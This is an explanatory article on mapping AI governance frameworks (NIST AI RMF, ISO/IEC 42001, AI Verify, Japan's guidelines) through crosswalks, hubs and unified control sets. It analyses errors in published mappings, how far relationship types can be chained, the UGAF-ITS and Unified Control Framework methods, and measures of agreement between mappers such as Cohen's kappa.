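| Accuracy and robustness | Part of "valid and reliable" | Part of safety |
| Resilience | Withstanding unexpected events and changes | No clear mention |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that protect autonomy, identity and dignity | No definition |
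| Explainability | A representation of how a system works | No definition |
| Fair competition, innovation | No definition | Both defined |

The second row matters to the shop whose chatbot invents refund policies, which is a problem of accuracy. The Japanese guidelines put accuracy under safety, while the AI RMF puts it under validity and reliability. Matching the two documents by the word "safety" would lead the shop to Measure 2.6, but it would miss Measure 2.5, which covers whether a system is valid and reliable. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* avoids this mistake by citing the Japanese safety principle in both places.

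Elsewhere, the concepts crosswalk is less informative than the terms crosswalk. For 33 of its 39 topics, the column on similarities and differences reads "No differences noted". These topics include privacy, explainability, and security with resilience, although the first crosswalk shows that the Japanese guidelines don't define privacy or explainability and barely mention resilience. A footnote explains that the phrase means only that the comparison found no major conceptual difference. A reader who took it to mean "equal" could easily draw the wrong conclusions when comparing Japan's guidelines with a third framework.

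The security row probably also contains an error. The only principle it cites from the main text of the guidelines is principle 8, but security is principle 5 in the first crosswalk. In a hub, such an error affects every comparison that uses the row, rather than just one as in an ordinary crosswalk.

### A catalogue made for the purpose

The Secure Controls Framework built its catalogue of controls as a hub. Because the catalogue is not itself one of the bank's 25 frameworks, the bank would need 25 crosswalks instead of 24, but these have relationship types. In its July 2025 mapping, Secure Controls Framework links the category Govern 1 as a whole to three controls:

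| Control in the catalogue | Relationship of Govern 1 to it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AAT-01, governance of AI and autonomous technologies | Subset of | 10 |
| GOV-02, publishing security and data protection documents | Intersects with | 8 |
| OPS-01.1, standard operating procedures | Intersects with | 8 |

AAT-01 repeats Govern 1 almost word for word. Both require policies, processes, procedures and practices for mapping, measuring and managing risks to be "in place, transparent and implemented effectively". AAT-01 also covers autonomous technologies, so it is slightly broader, which explains the label "subset of".

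The main advantage of a purpose-built hub is that its authors can write a new control when a framework contains something the catalogue lacks, whereas a company using the AI RMF as a hub has to work with NIST's text. But a control worded to fit one framework may suit the next one less well. In its March 2026 mapping of ISO/IEC 42001, Secure Controls Framework also classes clauses 4.1 (the organisation's context), 4.2 (the needs of interested parties), 4.4 (the management system) and 5.1 (leadership) as subsets of AAT-01. It is debatable whether knowing what interested parties need is part of having AI risk policies in place.

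### When two links make a third

Suppose a mapper has linked requirement A to a hub element H, and H to requirement C. Whether anything follows about A and C depends on the two relationship types:

| A and the hub | The hub and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is equal to H | Any type | The same type as between H and C |
| A is a subset of H | H is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
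| A is a superset of H | H is a superset of C | A is a superset of C |
| A is a superset of H | H is a subset of C | They overlap, because both contain H |
| A intersects with H | H is a subset of C | They overlap |
| A is a subset of H | H is a superset of C | Nothing |
| A intersects with H | H intersects with C | Nothing |

For example, keeping the chatbot's conversations is part of keeping records for all AI systems, which is part of keeping records for all software. The first requirement is therefore part of the third. This inference holds only if both links have the same rationale (wording, meaning or function) and refer to the same version of the hub.

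The last row of the table causes the most trouble, because "intersects with" is so common. Let A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, with B as the hub. A and B share 2, and B and C share 3, but A and C share nothing. The numbers could stand for tasks at the refund shop:

- A: test the chatbot's answers (1) and keep its conversations (2).
- B: keep its conversations (2) and train the staff (3).
- C: train the staff (3) and publish an address for complaints (4).

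An organisation that had done everything in A would have done nothing towards C. If C were {2, 4} instead, it would still intersect with B, but it would also intersect with A. The labels are the same in both cases, so a program that reads only the labels can't tell the two cases apart.

Two subsets of the same hub element need not overlap either. For example, AAT-01 connects Govern 1 to all four of the ISO clauses above, but Microsoft's direct crosswalk lists only 4.1 and 4.4 under the subcategories of Govern 1. It puts 5.1 under other categories and doesn't use 4.2.

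Most of the crosswalks on NIST's list have no relationship types, so none of these rules apply to them. Chaining two of them produces a list of pairs that might be related, and someone still has to check each pair.

### A triangle of published crosswalks

Three of the published crosswalks form a triangle, which makes it possible to check a chain against a direct comparison:

1. NIST (2023) linked the 19 categories of the AI RMF to items in AI Verify.
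2. AI Verify Foundation linked AI Verify to the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024.
3. Microsoft linked the subcategories of the AI RMF directly to ISO/IEC 42001. It cites Annex B, where each entry gives guidance on the Annex A control with the same number.

Comparing frameworks through AI Verify seems to work for Govern 1. The first crosswalk links Govern 1 to item 12.1 of AI Verify, under "Organisational Considerations", and the second links 12.1 to the A.4 controls on resources for AI systems. Microsoft's table makes the same connection, listing the five corresponding B.4 entries next to Govern 1.6, which covers the AI inventory.

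The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because NIST linked Govern 1 to a checklist item, 12.1, that still had no published text three months later. In January 2024, Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) filled in the wording of the other items NIST had cited, but for 12.1 it has only "[In development]".

The current check most like 12.1 is 9.12 in the 2025 edition, *AI Verify Testing Framework* (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025). It specifies mechanisms "to inventory AI systems", properly resourced in data, tooling, system and computing, and human resources, "according to organizational risk priorities". The beginning and end come from Govern 1.6, and the list in the middle follows the headings of the ISO resource controls. If 12.1 had similar wording, the chain and the direct link agree because the check already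 combined the two requirements. IMDA also consulted Microsoft, among other companies, on AI Verify, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, though that doesn't show that Microsoft influenced this item.

The rest of Govern 1 matches less well. The chain also leads to A.5 to A.8, which cover impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, and information for interested parties. Microsoft's table includes only A.6 from this group, and otherwise lists A.2, A.9 and A.10. The chain doesn't lead to A.2, which is the most obvious match because it is called "Policies related to AI" and Govern 1 begins with the word "Policies". The only AI Verify item that leads to A.2 is 12.7, and NIST's crosswalk stops at 12.6.

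### Where the chain breaks

Govern 6 is about risks from third-party software, data and other parts of the supply chain. Microsoft links it to just two ISO entries, "Allocating responsibilities" and "Suppliers", both in the group on third-party and customer relationships (A.10). The chain never gets there:

| AI Verify items that NIST links to Govern 6 | Subject | ISO controls that AI Verify Foundation links to them |
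|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | A privacy policy that discloses third-party involvement | A.8 Information for interested parties |
| 3.13 | Checking a vendor's claim about accuracy | A.6 AI system life cycle |
| 4.4, 4.5 | Predicting failures and having a backup | A.6 AI system life cycle |
| 8.1 to 8.4 | Data quality, origin, legal compliance and staff skills | A.7 Data, and A.6 for staff skills |
| 9.5 | Assessing the limits of a third-party "black box" model | A.6 AI system life cycle |

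Each link is defensible by itself. Item 9.5 belongs with Govern 6 because it concerns a third party's model, and with the life cycle controls because it involves assessing a model. The two links rely on different parts of the item, so the subject changes halfway along the chain, just as {1, 2} and {3, 4} each overlap with {2, 3} but have no element in common.

The two crosswalks also don't connect at A.10. AI Verify Foundation links it to items 9.6.1 to 9.8.1, but NIST's crosswalk cites nothing beyond 9.5. IMDA probably added the later items between the two crosswalks, since 9.5 was still the last accountability item that Future of Privacy Forum described in January 2024. A shop that buys its chatbot from a vendor and follows the chain from Govern 6 would therefore review its data and testing but never reach the control on agreeing who is responsible for what.

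Is Govern 6 an exception? Annex A has nine groups of controls, so the 19 AI RMF categories and these groups make 171 possible pairs. Counting a pair whenever a route links any part of the category to any part of the group gives the following result:

| | All nine groups | Without A.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the chain produces | 75 | 56 |
| Pairs in Microsoft's table | 74 | 57 |
| Pairs in both | 41 | 24 |
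| Matches to expect if the chain's pairs were random | About 32 | About 21 |

Govern 6 is the only category where the two routes have nothing in common, partly because the chain leads from all 19 categories to A.6, the broad group on the system life cycle. Without A.6, four more categories have no match, and the chain does barely better than chance. Two of those four, Map 4 and Manage 3, deal with third parties, as Govern 6 does.

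Microsoft's table contains mistakes of its own, so the count measures only whether the chain and the direct comparison lead to the same controls, not which is right. Some disagreement was inevitable because Microsoft's table uses the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, which AI Verify Foundation's table leaves out. Still, a company that relied on the chain would miss 33 of the 74 pairs that a direct comparison found.

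The 2025 edition of AI Verify drops section 12 and renumbers many of the remaining checks. NIST (2025) uses the new numbers in its crosswalk to the Generative AI Profile, but the 2024 ISO crosswalk uses the old ones. Item 9.5, for example, used to be about black-box models and now covers internal roles and responsibilities, so a program that joined the two crosswalks by number would link an action on the periodic review of risks to the controls on designing AI systems. It would also lose the inventory row, which had agreed. All three inventory actions now lead to security check 5.5.1, but the ISO crosswalk links item 5.5 to the life cycle controls (A.6), not the resource controls (A.4). One of the three also leads to 9.12, which isn't in the ISO crosswalk.

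The new edition fills the gap on suppliers. Item 9.7 now says that responsibilities should be clear between partners, suppliers, customers and third parties, which closely matches the headings under A.10. Eight of the Generative AI Profile's suggested actions on third parties map to item 9.7. An ISO crosswalk that used the new numbers would probably link those actions to A.10.

### How the choice of hub filters the comparison

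The missing supplier link shows a general problem with hubs. If two frameworks share a requirement but the hub has no element for it, a comparison through the hub will show no connection between them on that requirement, and the reader can't tell this from a real difference.

Comparing frameworks through the AI RMF leaves out technical tests. NIST and IMDA omitted AI Verify's tests from their 2023 crosswalk because, as FPF explains, the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to map them to. FPF adds that the tests can still help a company achieve AI RMF outcomes, for example by measuring how a model's performance varies between groups of people, which helps with Measure 2.11 on fairness. But if another country's toolkit had the same fairness test, a comparison through the AI RMF crosswalks would not show the match.

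The 39 topics in the concepts crosswalk come from NIST's Playbook for the AI RMF, so fair competition and innovation have no row, even though businesses should promote both under Japan's guidelines. If Japan's guidelines were the common framework instead, both would have a row, and the AI RMF would have a visible gap in each.

The people who write a hub framework also bring their own views of what matters. In a note on clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, Secure Controls Framework objects that the clause's reference to climate change has nothing to do with cybersecurity and serves a political agenda. It still links the clause to a control on environmental impact, but a stricter mapper with the same opinion might have left that link out.

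Very general hub elements cause the opposite problem by making unlike requirements look related. AAT-01 does this for Govern 1 and the ISO clause on interested parties. A hub with narrower elements would separate them, but it would have many more rows to map and leave more requirements without a matching element.

AI Verify is also a hub, though a small one, so companies have a choice. AI Verify Foundation has mapped it to the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. A firm interested mainly in testing would probably learn more by comparing frameworks through AI Verify, while a security team would find more of the subjects it works on in the Secure Controls Framework. The bank with 25 frameworks could keep its 24 hub crosswalks for a general overview and add direct crosswalks for the three or four pairs it relies on most.

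## Merging several frameworks into one set of controls

A hub lets the bank compare its 25 frameworks, but its staff still have 25 lists of requirements to follow. The bank could shorten the work by grouping matching obligations and writing one unified control for each group, so that carrying out the control once satisfies every obligation in the group. If the control links to its sources, several assessors can use the same record.

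A crosswalk can record that two requirements intersect without resolving their differences. A unified control needs a single wording, so the mapper has to decide how to handle those differences.

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) includes its rules for making these decisions. It merges ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the AI RMF into one set of controls for AI in transport. In one example, roadside equipment at a junction detects pedestrians using models that a cloud operator updates. If the system misses a pedestrian, the car maker can blame the roadside data, the roadside company can blame the cloud operator's update, and the cloud operator can blame the roadside settings. Each can show that it complied with its own reading of one framework.

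### From 154 obligations to 12 controls

The method has five phases:

1. Extraction: split each framework into obligations that an assessor can check separately, and note the minimum evidence for each.
2. Coding: label each obligation by subject, type, kind of evidence, responsible role, stage of the system's life and tier, meaning vehicle, roadside or cloud.
3. Alignment: compare obligations in pairs, using three tests.
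4. Synthesis: write one control for each matching group, and record why any source took precedence.
5. Evidence: give each control a main record, and name the tiers that can produce it.

The extraction phase already involves choices about what to leave out:

| Source | Starting point | Change | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 38 controls in Annex A | Added 17 requirements from the main clauses | 55 |
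| EU AI Act | About 45 high-risk requirements | Dropped 8 on outside assessment, market surveillance and CE marking | 37 |
| AI RMF | 72 subcategories | Dropped 10 on organisational profiling and stakeholder engagement | 62 |

The 154 obligations became 12 controls in eight domains, with 20 records as evidence. Because of the exclusions, a company that followed the 12 controls could easily forget to list its AI systems. Butt and colleagues associate organisational profiling with Govern 1 and Govern 2, and their table of controls doesn't cite Govern 1.6, the AI inventory. It is also unclear where the exclusions end, because Govern 1.3 to 1.5 appear in the table as sources for the documentation control.

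### Deciding whether two obligations can merge

In the alignment phase, the mapper asks three questions about each pair:

- Intent: do both obligations require the same action on the same thing? The things come from a fixed list that includes risk registers, datasets, oversight mechanisms and suppliers.
- Evidence: would one record satisfy an assessor who asked about either obligation?
- Strictness: does everything that satisfies one obligation also satisfy the other?

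| Intent | Evidence | Strictness | What the mapper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | One record is enough | Each guarantees the other | Writes one control with one record |
| Same | One record is enough | Only one guarantees the other | Uses the stricter obligation and keeps a link to the weaker one |
| Same | Separate records needed | Any result | Writes one control with several records |
| Same | Either | Neither guarantees the other | Writes one control that requires both |
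| Same thing, different action | Not applicable | Not applicable | Keeps the obligation as an extension, linked to the nearest control |
| Only an outside body can act | Not applicable | Not applicable | Excludes the obligation and reports a gap |

Obligations about different things are never merged, even if their wording is similar. This rule would have prevented the confusion between "resourced" in Govern 1.6 and "resources" in ISO/IEC 42001.

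A pair of obligations fits two rows if it needs separate records and neither obligation is stricter, although Butt and colleagues say that every pair fits exactly one. This does little harm, since the mapper can write one control that requires both obligations and attach two records.

Contradictory requirements are a bigger problem. If one framework requires an organisation to keep chatbot conversations for a year and another requires it to delete them after 30 days, meeting one requirement doesn't meet the other. A mapper following the table would therefore write a control that requires both, which no organisation could carry out. The table needs another row for pairs of requirements that can't both be met.

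### What "stricter" means

One obligation, a, is stricter than another, b, if every implementation that satisfies a also satisfies b, but some implementations satisfy b without satisfying a. Formally, S(a) ⊊ S(b), where S(x) is the set of all implementations that satisfy obligation x.

This ordering runs opposite to a comparison of content. Take two obligations for the refund shop:

- a: keep the chatbot's conversations and check 100 of them every week.
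- b: keep the chatbot's conversations.

| What the mapper compares | Obligation a | Obligation b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the text | Keep, check | Keep | a is the larger set |
| Shops that comply | Those that keep and check | All those that keep | a is the smaller set |

Adding a task to a requirement makes the text longer and the group of organisations that comply smaller. The set labels that Scarfone and colleagues describe compare the content of requirements, so the "superset" is normally the stricter one. In their example on physical access, the superset covers all assets and the subset covers only data and devices. A mapper who thought the labels compared the groups of complying organisations would take the "subset" to be stricter. Always choosing it would build a library from the weakest version of each requirement.

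A longer requirement is harder to satisfy when an organisation has to do everything in it, but adding exceptions or alternatives makes a requirement easier to satisfy. For example, "check 100 conversations a week or run an automatic filter" is longer than "check 100 conversations a week" but easier to satisfy, because an organisation can choose either option.

In the synthesis phase, Butt and colleagues choose the strictest obligation that someone inside the deployment can carry out. The idea predates AI governance, and Gordon and Breaux (2012) called a similar method "requirements water marking" in *Reconciling multi-jurisdictional legal requirements*, after the high-water mark that the strictest rule sets.

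Annex IV of the AI Act has the strictest documentation requirements. It specifies content such as training methods, datasets and evaluation procedures, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires "documented information" in general terms. The unified control therefore uses a technical file with the Annex IV headings and links the ISO and NIST requirements to its sections.

The choice is complicated by a difference in scope, because Annex IV describes one AI system and the ISO standard covers an organisation. Butt and colleagues' list of ISO documents includes an AI policy and staff competence records, which a complete Annex IV file need not contain. By their own definition, therefore, Annex IV is stricter only about the documents that describe a system.

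Dhiman's taxonomy also has one control library and a shared body of evidence, but it keeps such differences visible by recording separately what each framework governs and its method of assessing risk. A bank could use one set of test results for its credit-scoring model and still record a separate risk rating under each framework.

Legal force can also be mistaken for strictness. For risk assessment, Butt and colleagues give precedence to Article 9 of the AI Act as "mandatory, strictest". Only "strictest" fits their definition, since a voluntary standard can be stricter than a law. They consider Article 9 stricter than the ISO standard because it requires risk management throughout a system's life, while the ISO standard requires periodic reviews. But their decision table uses the risk register as its example of obligations where meeting either one guarantees meeting the other.

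Choosing the strictest rule also makes some companies do more than they need to. A shop that adopted all 12 controls for its refund chatbot would take on much of the EU's regime for high-risk systems, even though the chatbot isn't one. The shop could use the links to find the weaker ISO or NIST requirement, but then it would be working from separate frameworks again.

### Two controls that share a report

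Butt and colleagues trace one group of obligations, those on data quality, through all five phases. They start with 12 obligations, four from ISO/IEC 42001, five from Article 10 of the AI Act and three from the Map 2 category of the AI RMF.

All 12 receive the same labels, for data governance at the roadside and cloud tiers. The labels exclude vehicles because vehicles run finished models and hold none of the training data.

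The intent test then splits the group into two controls, UC-03 on data quality and UC-04 on bias. Every obligation concerns datasets, but some require an organisation to make the data relevant, representative and complete, and others require it to look for unfair bias.

For data quality, Butt and colleagues judge Article 10 stricter than the ISO controls because it sets out the required practices in detail. They keep Article 10(5) as an extension. It allows organisations to use sensitive personal data to detect bias under certain conditions, and neither of the other frameworks has a similar permission. The strictness test would make little sense here, since organisations don't have to use a permission.

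Both controls then use one data quality report, which also serves all three frameworks. The roadside company produces the report because its sensors generate the data, but the transport authority is legally accountable. A contract has to oblige the company to deliver the report and the authority to accept it. Without that contract, the authority could have no evidence that anyone had carried out its duty.

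The example shows that a control can be split without creating more paperwork, but some of its details are inconsistent. The decision table lists data quality as a case that needs several records instead of one. The software still counts 12 source obligations for UC-03 after the split, but the table of controls lists only nine. One of those nine, Measure 2.6, concerns safety and wasn't among the original 12. The list of roadside evidence also includes a separate report on bias, so splitting the control may create more paperwork than the example suggests.

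### Keeping both requirements for human oversight

No framework has the strictest requirement for human oversight, because the frameworks require different things. Article 14 of the AI Act specifies how people must be able to intervene in a system, while Butt and colleagues describe the ISO requirement as documented management of oversight.

The unified controls require both a way for people to intervene and written documentation, because an organisation can have one without the other. For example, one city might let control-room staff override its traffic lights but never have written down who may do so, while another might have thorough written procedures but no override. UC-05 covers designing the system so that people can understand it and intervene, and UC-06 covers the override itself.

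### Four simulated deployments

Butt and colleagues wrote software that reads a short description of a deployment and determines which controls apply. The description names each AI component, its tier, its risk level and its owner. The researchers wrote four of these descriptions, based on published transport architectures. No operator supplied data or reviewed the descriptions.

| Deployment | AI components | Owners | Tiers | Average coverage | Separate documents | Shared records | Reduction |
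|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban junction | 12 | 3 | 3 | 91.7% | 37 | 20 | 45.9% |
| Motorway corridor | 7 | 3 | 3 | 91.7% | 37 | 20 | 45.9% |
| Bus corridor | 5 | 2 | 2 | 91.7% | 36 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Rural junction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 16 | 12 | 25.0% |

In the three-tier deployments, coverage is 52 of 55 obligations (94.5%) for ISO/IEC 42001, 34 of 37 (91.9%) for the AI Act and 55 of 62 (88.7%) for the AI RMF. These percentages include only the obligations that remained after extraction. Measured against all 72 subcategories of the AI RMF, 55 would be about 76%.

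An obligation counts as covered if it links to a control that applies in the deployment. The software does not check whether anyone carries out the control, so an operator with an empty risk register would get the same score as one with a careful register. Coverage depends only on which tiers are present. The urban junction and the motorway corridor have the same tiers, so their results were bound to match and they count as only one test.

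The rural junction scores lower because the software assigns supplier assessment to the cloud tier, which the junction doesn't have. But a rural road authority that buys a pedestrian detector still has a supplier to assess, and Butt and colleagues say that assessment is the buyer's job. The lower score therefore comes from how they model ownership, and the authority might need supplier assessment more than most.

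### How much paperwork the merger saves

The 45.9% reduction depends on the siloed baseline, the set of documents a company would produce if it handled each framework separately. Butt and colleagues list 37 documents: 15 for ISO/IEC 42001, 12 for the AI Act and 10 for the AI RMF. For each document, they give its source clause, the tiers that produce it and the controls it supports. For example, an ISO risk assessment, the AI Act's risk management documentation and a NIST record of context and risks all support the same unified control on risk assessment.

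The merged set has 20 records, of which 16 serve all three frameworks. But four of the 37 separate documents support none of the 12 controls: the internal audit results, the management review, the EU declaration of conformity and a record of governance roles. A company would still need these after the merger, which would bring the total to 24 and lower the reduction to 35%.

When Butt and colleagues tested other baselines, the reduction fell to 39.4% with 33 separate documents and rose to 51.2% with 41. They acknowledge that the list reflects their judgement of what companies would write, not a count from real companies. The reduction is also in the number of documents, not necessarily in the work, since one technical file that replaces several short reports could take just as long to prepare.

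A second sensitivity test varied the number of controls:

| How obligations merge | Controls | Controls that draw on all three frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever they concern the same domain | 8 | 100% |
| When they require the same action on the same thing | 12 | 100% |
| Only within one framework | 36 | 0% |

The result in the last row was almost inevitable, because a control that merges obligations from one framework can't draw on three. More usefully, none of the measures favours 12 controls over eight. Butt and colleagues prefer 12 because it separates activities that happen at different times, such as designing human oversight and intervening in a running system. That reason is sensible but rests on judgement, and another team could reasonably choose ten or 15.

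They also score whether a deployment has enough substance to produce the evidence, with the formula D = 0.5d + 0.2r + 0.3s, where d is the number of components per tier divided by four (capped at 1), r is the share of components that are high-risk, and s is the number of owners divided by the highest number in any scenario. The urban junction has the maximum value for all three and should score 1, but the published score is 0.94. Having more owners also raises the score, even though the framework was meant to solve the problem of divided ownership.

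### Why they don't claim readiness for compliance

Butt and colleagues separate three levels of evidence. For the first, they checked that every link in their database leads somewhere. For the second, they checked how the results change from one simulated deployment to another. The third would require outside experts to review the mapping, or auditors to use it on a real transport system, and nobody has done either. They therefore describe their results as properties of the catalogue and do not claim that an operator using it would pass an audit.

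They also haven't measured whether two people using their coding rules would reach the same result, but they plan to have two independent practitioners code 30 of the obligations. The conflicting treatment of the risk register and the data quality report suggests that even the people who wrote the rules can apply them inconsistently.

### Checking the ISO references

An auditor should be able to start from any of the 12 controls and find the clauses it is based on. This often fails for Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, because Butt and colleagues cite numbers up to A.18 and the annex ends at A.10. AI Verify Foundation's crosswalk lists all 38 controls, from A.2.2 to A.10.4, and the matching guidance in Standards Australia's contents list also stops at B.10. The higher numbers don't come from a newer edition, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the standard, *Information technology*, still refers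 to the 2023 edition.

| Unified control | Number cited | What the standard has there | Closer match by title |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC-03 Data quality | A.7.1–A.7.3 | An objective, data for development, acquisition of data | A.7.4 Quality of data |
| UC-05 and UC-06 Human oversight | A.15 | Nothing | None |
| UC-07 Documentation | A.12 | Nothing | A.6.2.7 Technical documentation |
| UC-08 Transparency | A.13–A.14 | Nothing | A.8.2 Information for users |
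| UC-09 Accuracy | A.9 | Use of AI systems | A.6.2.4 Verification and validation |
| UC-10 Robustness and security | A.10 | Third-party and customer relationships | None |
| UC-11 Suppliers | A.18 | Nothing | A.10.3 Suppliers |
| UC-12 Incidents | A.16–A.17 | Nothing | A.8.4 Communication of incidents |

Six of the 12 controls cite parts of Annex A that don't exist, and UC-09 and UC-10 cite parts that cover a different subject. References to the main clauses are more reliable. Clause 7.5, for instance, does cover documented information.

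Despite these errors, the software reports 100% traceability with no broken links. It checks whether each database entry connects to a control and a record, but not whether the ISO number is real. Correcting the numbers may well leave the grouping by subject unchanged, since most of the invalid ones have an obvious replacement. The human oversight entry is the hardest to correct because Annex A has no control with that title. The claim that neither source is stricter requires comparing Article 14 with an ISO text, and that text can't be identified. A mapper could start with the life cycle controls in A.6.2, because AI Verify Foundation links its own human oversight checks to them.

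Similar mistakes appear elsewhere. A guide from the Cloud Security Alliance describes A.7 as two controls on transparency, but it has five controls on data. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, which maps the standard to SP 800-53, gives A.2.3 the title "AI roles and responsibilities", which belongs to A.3.2. ISO charges for the full text, and mappers who rely on second-hand summaries instead may be copying such errors from them. The contents list is free, though, and checking control numbers against it takes a few minutes.

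### The Unified Control Framework

In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) started with risks rather than requirements. All three work at Credo AI, which develops AI governance software. They compiled 50 risk scenarios of 15 types, ranging from toxic content to dependence on a single vendor, and derived 38 of the scenarios from existing lists. They then wrote at least one control for every risk, more than 100 in total, combined overlapping controls until 41 remained, and later added a 42nd.

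Each control addresses about four scenarios on average. Testing a system with deliberate attacks addresses the most, at eight. For the refund shop, the relevant scenario is "false or misleading information", and Control-020, which covers checking the accuracy of a system's output, would be a good fit.

| | UGAF-ITS | Unified Control Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 154 obligations from three frameworks | 50 risk scenarios |
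| Unified controls | 12 | 42 |
| Where requirements differ | Uses the strictest, or requires both | Keeps the control general and adds tasks for each law |
| Test | Four simulated deployments | One state law |

Adding tasks for each law to a shared control avoids imposing the strictest rule on everyone. For example, a New York City law requires a particular calculation of whether a system disadvantages some groups. Eisenberg and colleagues link the law to a general control on fairness testing and add the calculation as a task, which companies not covered by the law can skip. But the control alone gives a company little detail. Someone still has to work out the right tasks for each system, with only default guidance from the framework.

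The three tested their controls against Colorado's 2024 AI law, since repealed and replaced. They report matching 13 of 14 requirements, but their method and appendix have only 12. The unmatched requirement was to disclose any discrimination that a high-risk system had caused, so they added Control-042, on responding to incidents, to cover it.

The test was fairly easy because the people who wrote the controls also did the matching and could add a control wherever one was missing. The 12 requirements used ten different controls, so there was little merging, and a test on a single law can't show how well the framework reconciles several. Some matches also need work. The law is mainly about discrimination, but the control matched to its impact assessment mentions employment, economic systems, power and culture, but not discrimination.

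Eisenberg et al. acknowledge other limits. They don't estimate how much each control reduces a risk, they validated the risks and controls mainly by interviewing colleagues, and no outsider has assessed whether using the framework leads to compliance.

### Controls that nobody carries out

Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, objects that a company can link a control to the right regulation while the control goes "silently unenforced". In Shariff's main example, company policy requires a regional director to approve large discounts. The sales staff still take these decisions to the previous director, whom they trust, and the computer system still lists that person as the approver. The policy and any crosswalk based on it would look correct.

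The objection applies to every mapping, including UGAF-ITS, because a mapping compares documents. Eisenberg and colleagues accept this and say independent evaluation is critical. Shariff proposes measuring the gap between documented and actual authority by comparing decision logs with emails, studying who contacts whom, and interviewing staff, but hasn't yet tried this in a real organisation.

Better evidence can narrow the gap in the meantime. For access control, Eisenberg and colleagues ask for configuration files and logs of who used the system, as well as a written policy. The refund shop could likewise keep an automatic log of the conversations its manager opens. If the manager stopped reading them in March and copied old figures onto each new score sheet, the log would show no conversations opened since then.

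Such checks matter more when frameworks share evidence. When three teams keep separate records, a false one may contradict the other two. Once the controls are merged, the same score sheet might go to an ISO auditor, a business customer and a regulator, and one invented figure would mislead all three.

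## Who draws the mappings, how reliable they are and how they are kept current

Every link in a crosswalk depends on someone's judgement that two requirements match, and that person often works for the organisation that owns one of the documents. On NIST's list, for example, Singapore's IMDA mapped its own AI Verify, and the software group BSA mapped its own framework. Scarfone and colleagues want document owners to help make and review mappings because they can supply context that outsiders lack. But owners benefit if their document appears to fit a well-known framework, so a second mapper with no stake in either document is a useful check.

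People have made most mappings by hand. Mussmann (2022), in *Mapping Informationssicherheitsstandards*, found that 43% of the approaches in the literature on mapping security standards used no automation, 6% were fully automated and the rest were partly automated. Fernandes, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Integrating Security and Risk Standards*, reviewed 25 papers on manual methods and concluded that these methods are cumbersome and produce a single mapping without the reasoning behind it.

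### Why experts disagree

Two experts can disagree about how two provisions relate without either being wrong, because they may have different purposes in mind, or one may compare wording while the other compares effects. They can also disagree about how much a very general requirement covers.

In *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations*, Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025) mapped the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for products that connect to a network, to the defences in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They matched each defence to only one requirement in the Act. But the requirement to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability relates to almost any defence, and the three disagreed about when to use it. They agreed to use it only when no other requirement fit. Considering it first would have produced a very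 different table from the same two documents.

The three mappers recorded only four disagreements about links between the two documents, but this count may understate how much their judgements differed. One of them drafted the whole mapping and the other two reviewed it, and a reviewer may accept a plausible link even if they would have chosen a different one from scratch. To measure agreement properly, mappers have to work independently and then compare their answers.

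### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of pairs on which two mappers give the same answer. It flatters them when links are rare, because both will answer "no link" most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each mapper chooses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

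Suppose two mappers each judge the same 100 pairs of requirements:

| | Second mapper links the pair | Second mapper doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First mapper links the pair | 8 | 6 |
| First mapper doesn't | 6 | 80 |

The two mappers agree on 88 of the 100 pairs, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.88. Each of them links 14 pairs. By chance, they would both link a pair 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 of the time and both reject it 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74 of the time, so chance agreement (p_e) is about 0.76. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. This describes their agreement more fairly than 88%, because they agree on only eight of the 20 pairs that at least one of them linked.

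According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers generally consider a kappa above 0.6 acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. But the figure depends on how the calculation treats small disagreements. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items on a four-point scale, and their ratings gave a kappa of 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less. Changing one rating would have moved the higher figure by about 0.13. Discounting small disagreements makes sense for the strength scores in some crosswalks, since 8 is closer to 10 than 2 is, but it is harder to justify for relationship types such as "subset of" and "intersects with", which have no natural order.

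### What studies of agreement have found

One security mapping has figures for both methods and people. Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, linked the 203 attack techniques in ATT&CK to 73 tasks for protecting the software supply chain. They looked for links in four ways:

- following chains of existing crosswalks between other frameworks
- asking a language model about each pair
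- matching ATT&CK's own list of defences to the tasks
- reading 106 reports on three real attacks

Together the four methods produced 4,458 different links. Agreement between them was only 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of answers. Hamer and colleagues kept the 251 links (about 6%) that at least three methods had found.

For a later version, two researchers independently checked 437 of the remaining links. They disagreed on 26, with a kappa of 0.85. Their task was easier than the methods' task, so this result doesn't show that people are far more consistent than methods. The researchers only confirmed or rejected links that at least two methods had already proposed, whereas the methods had to find links among nearly 15,000 possible pairs. Two experts who each build a crosswalk from scratch might agree much less.

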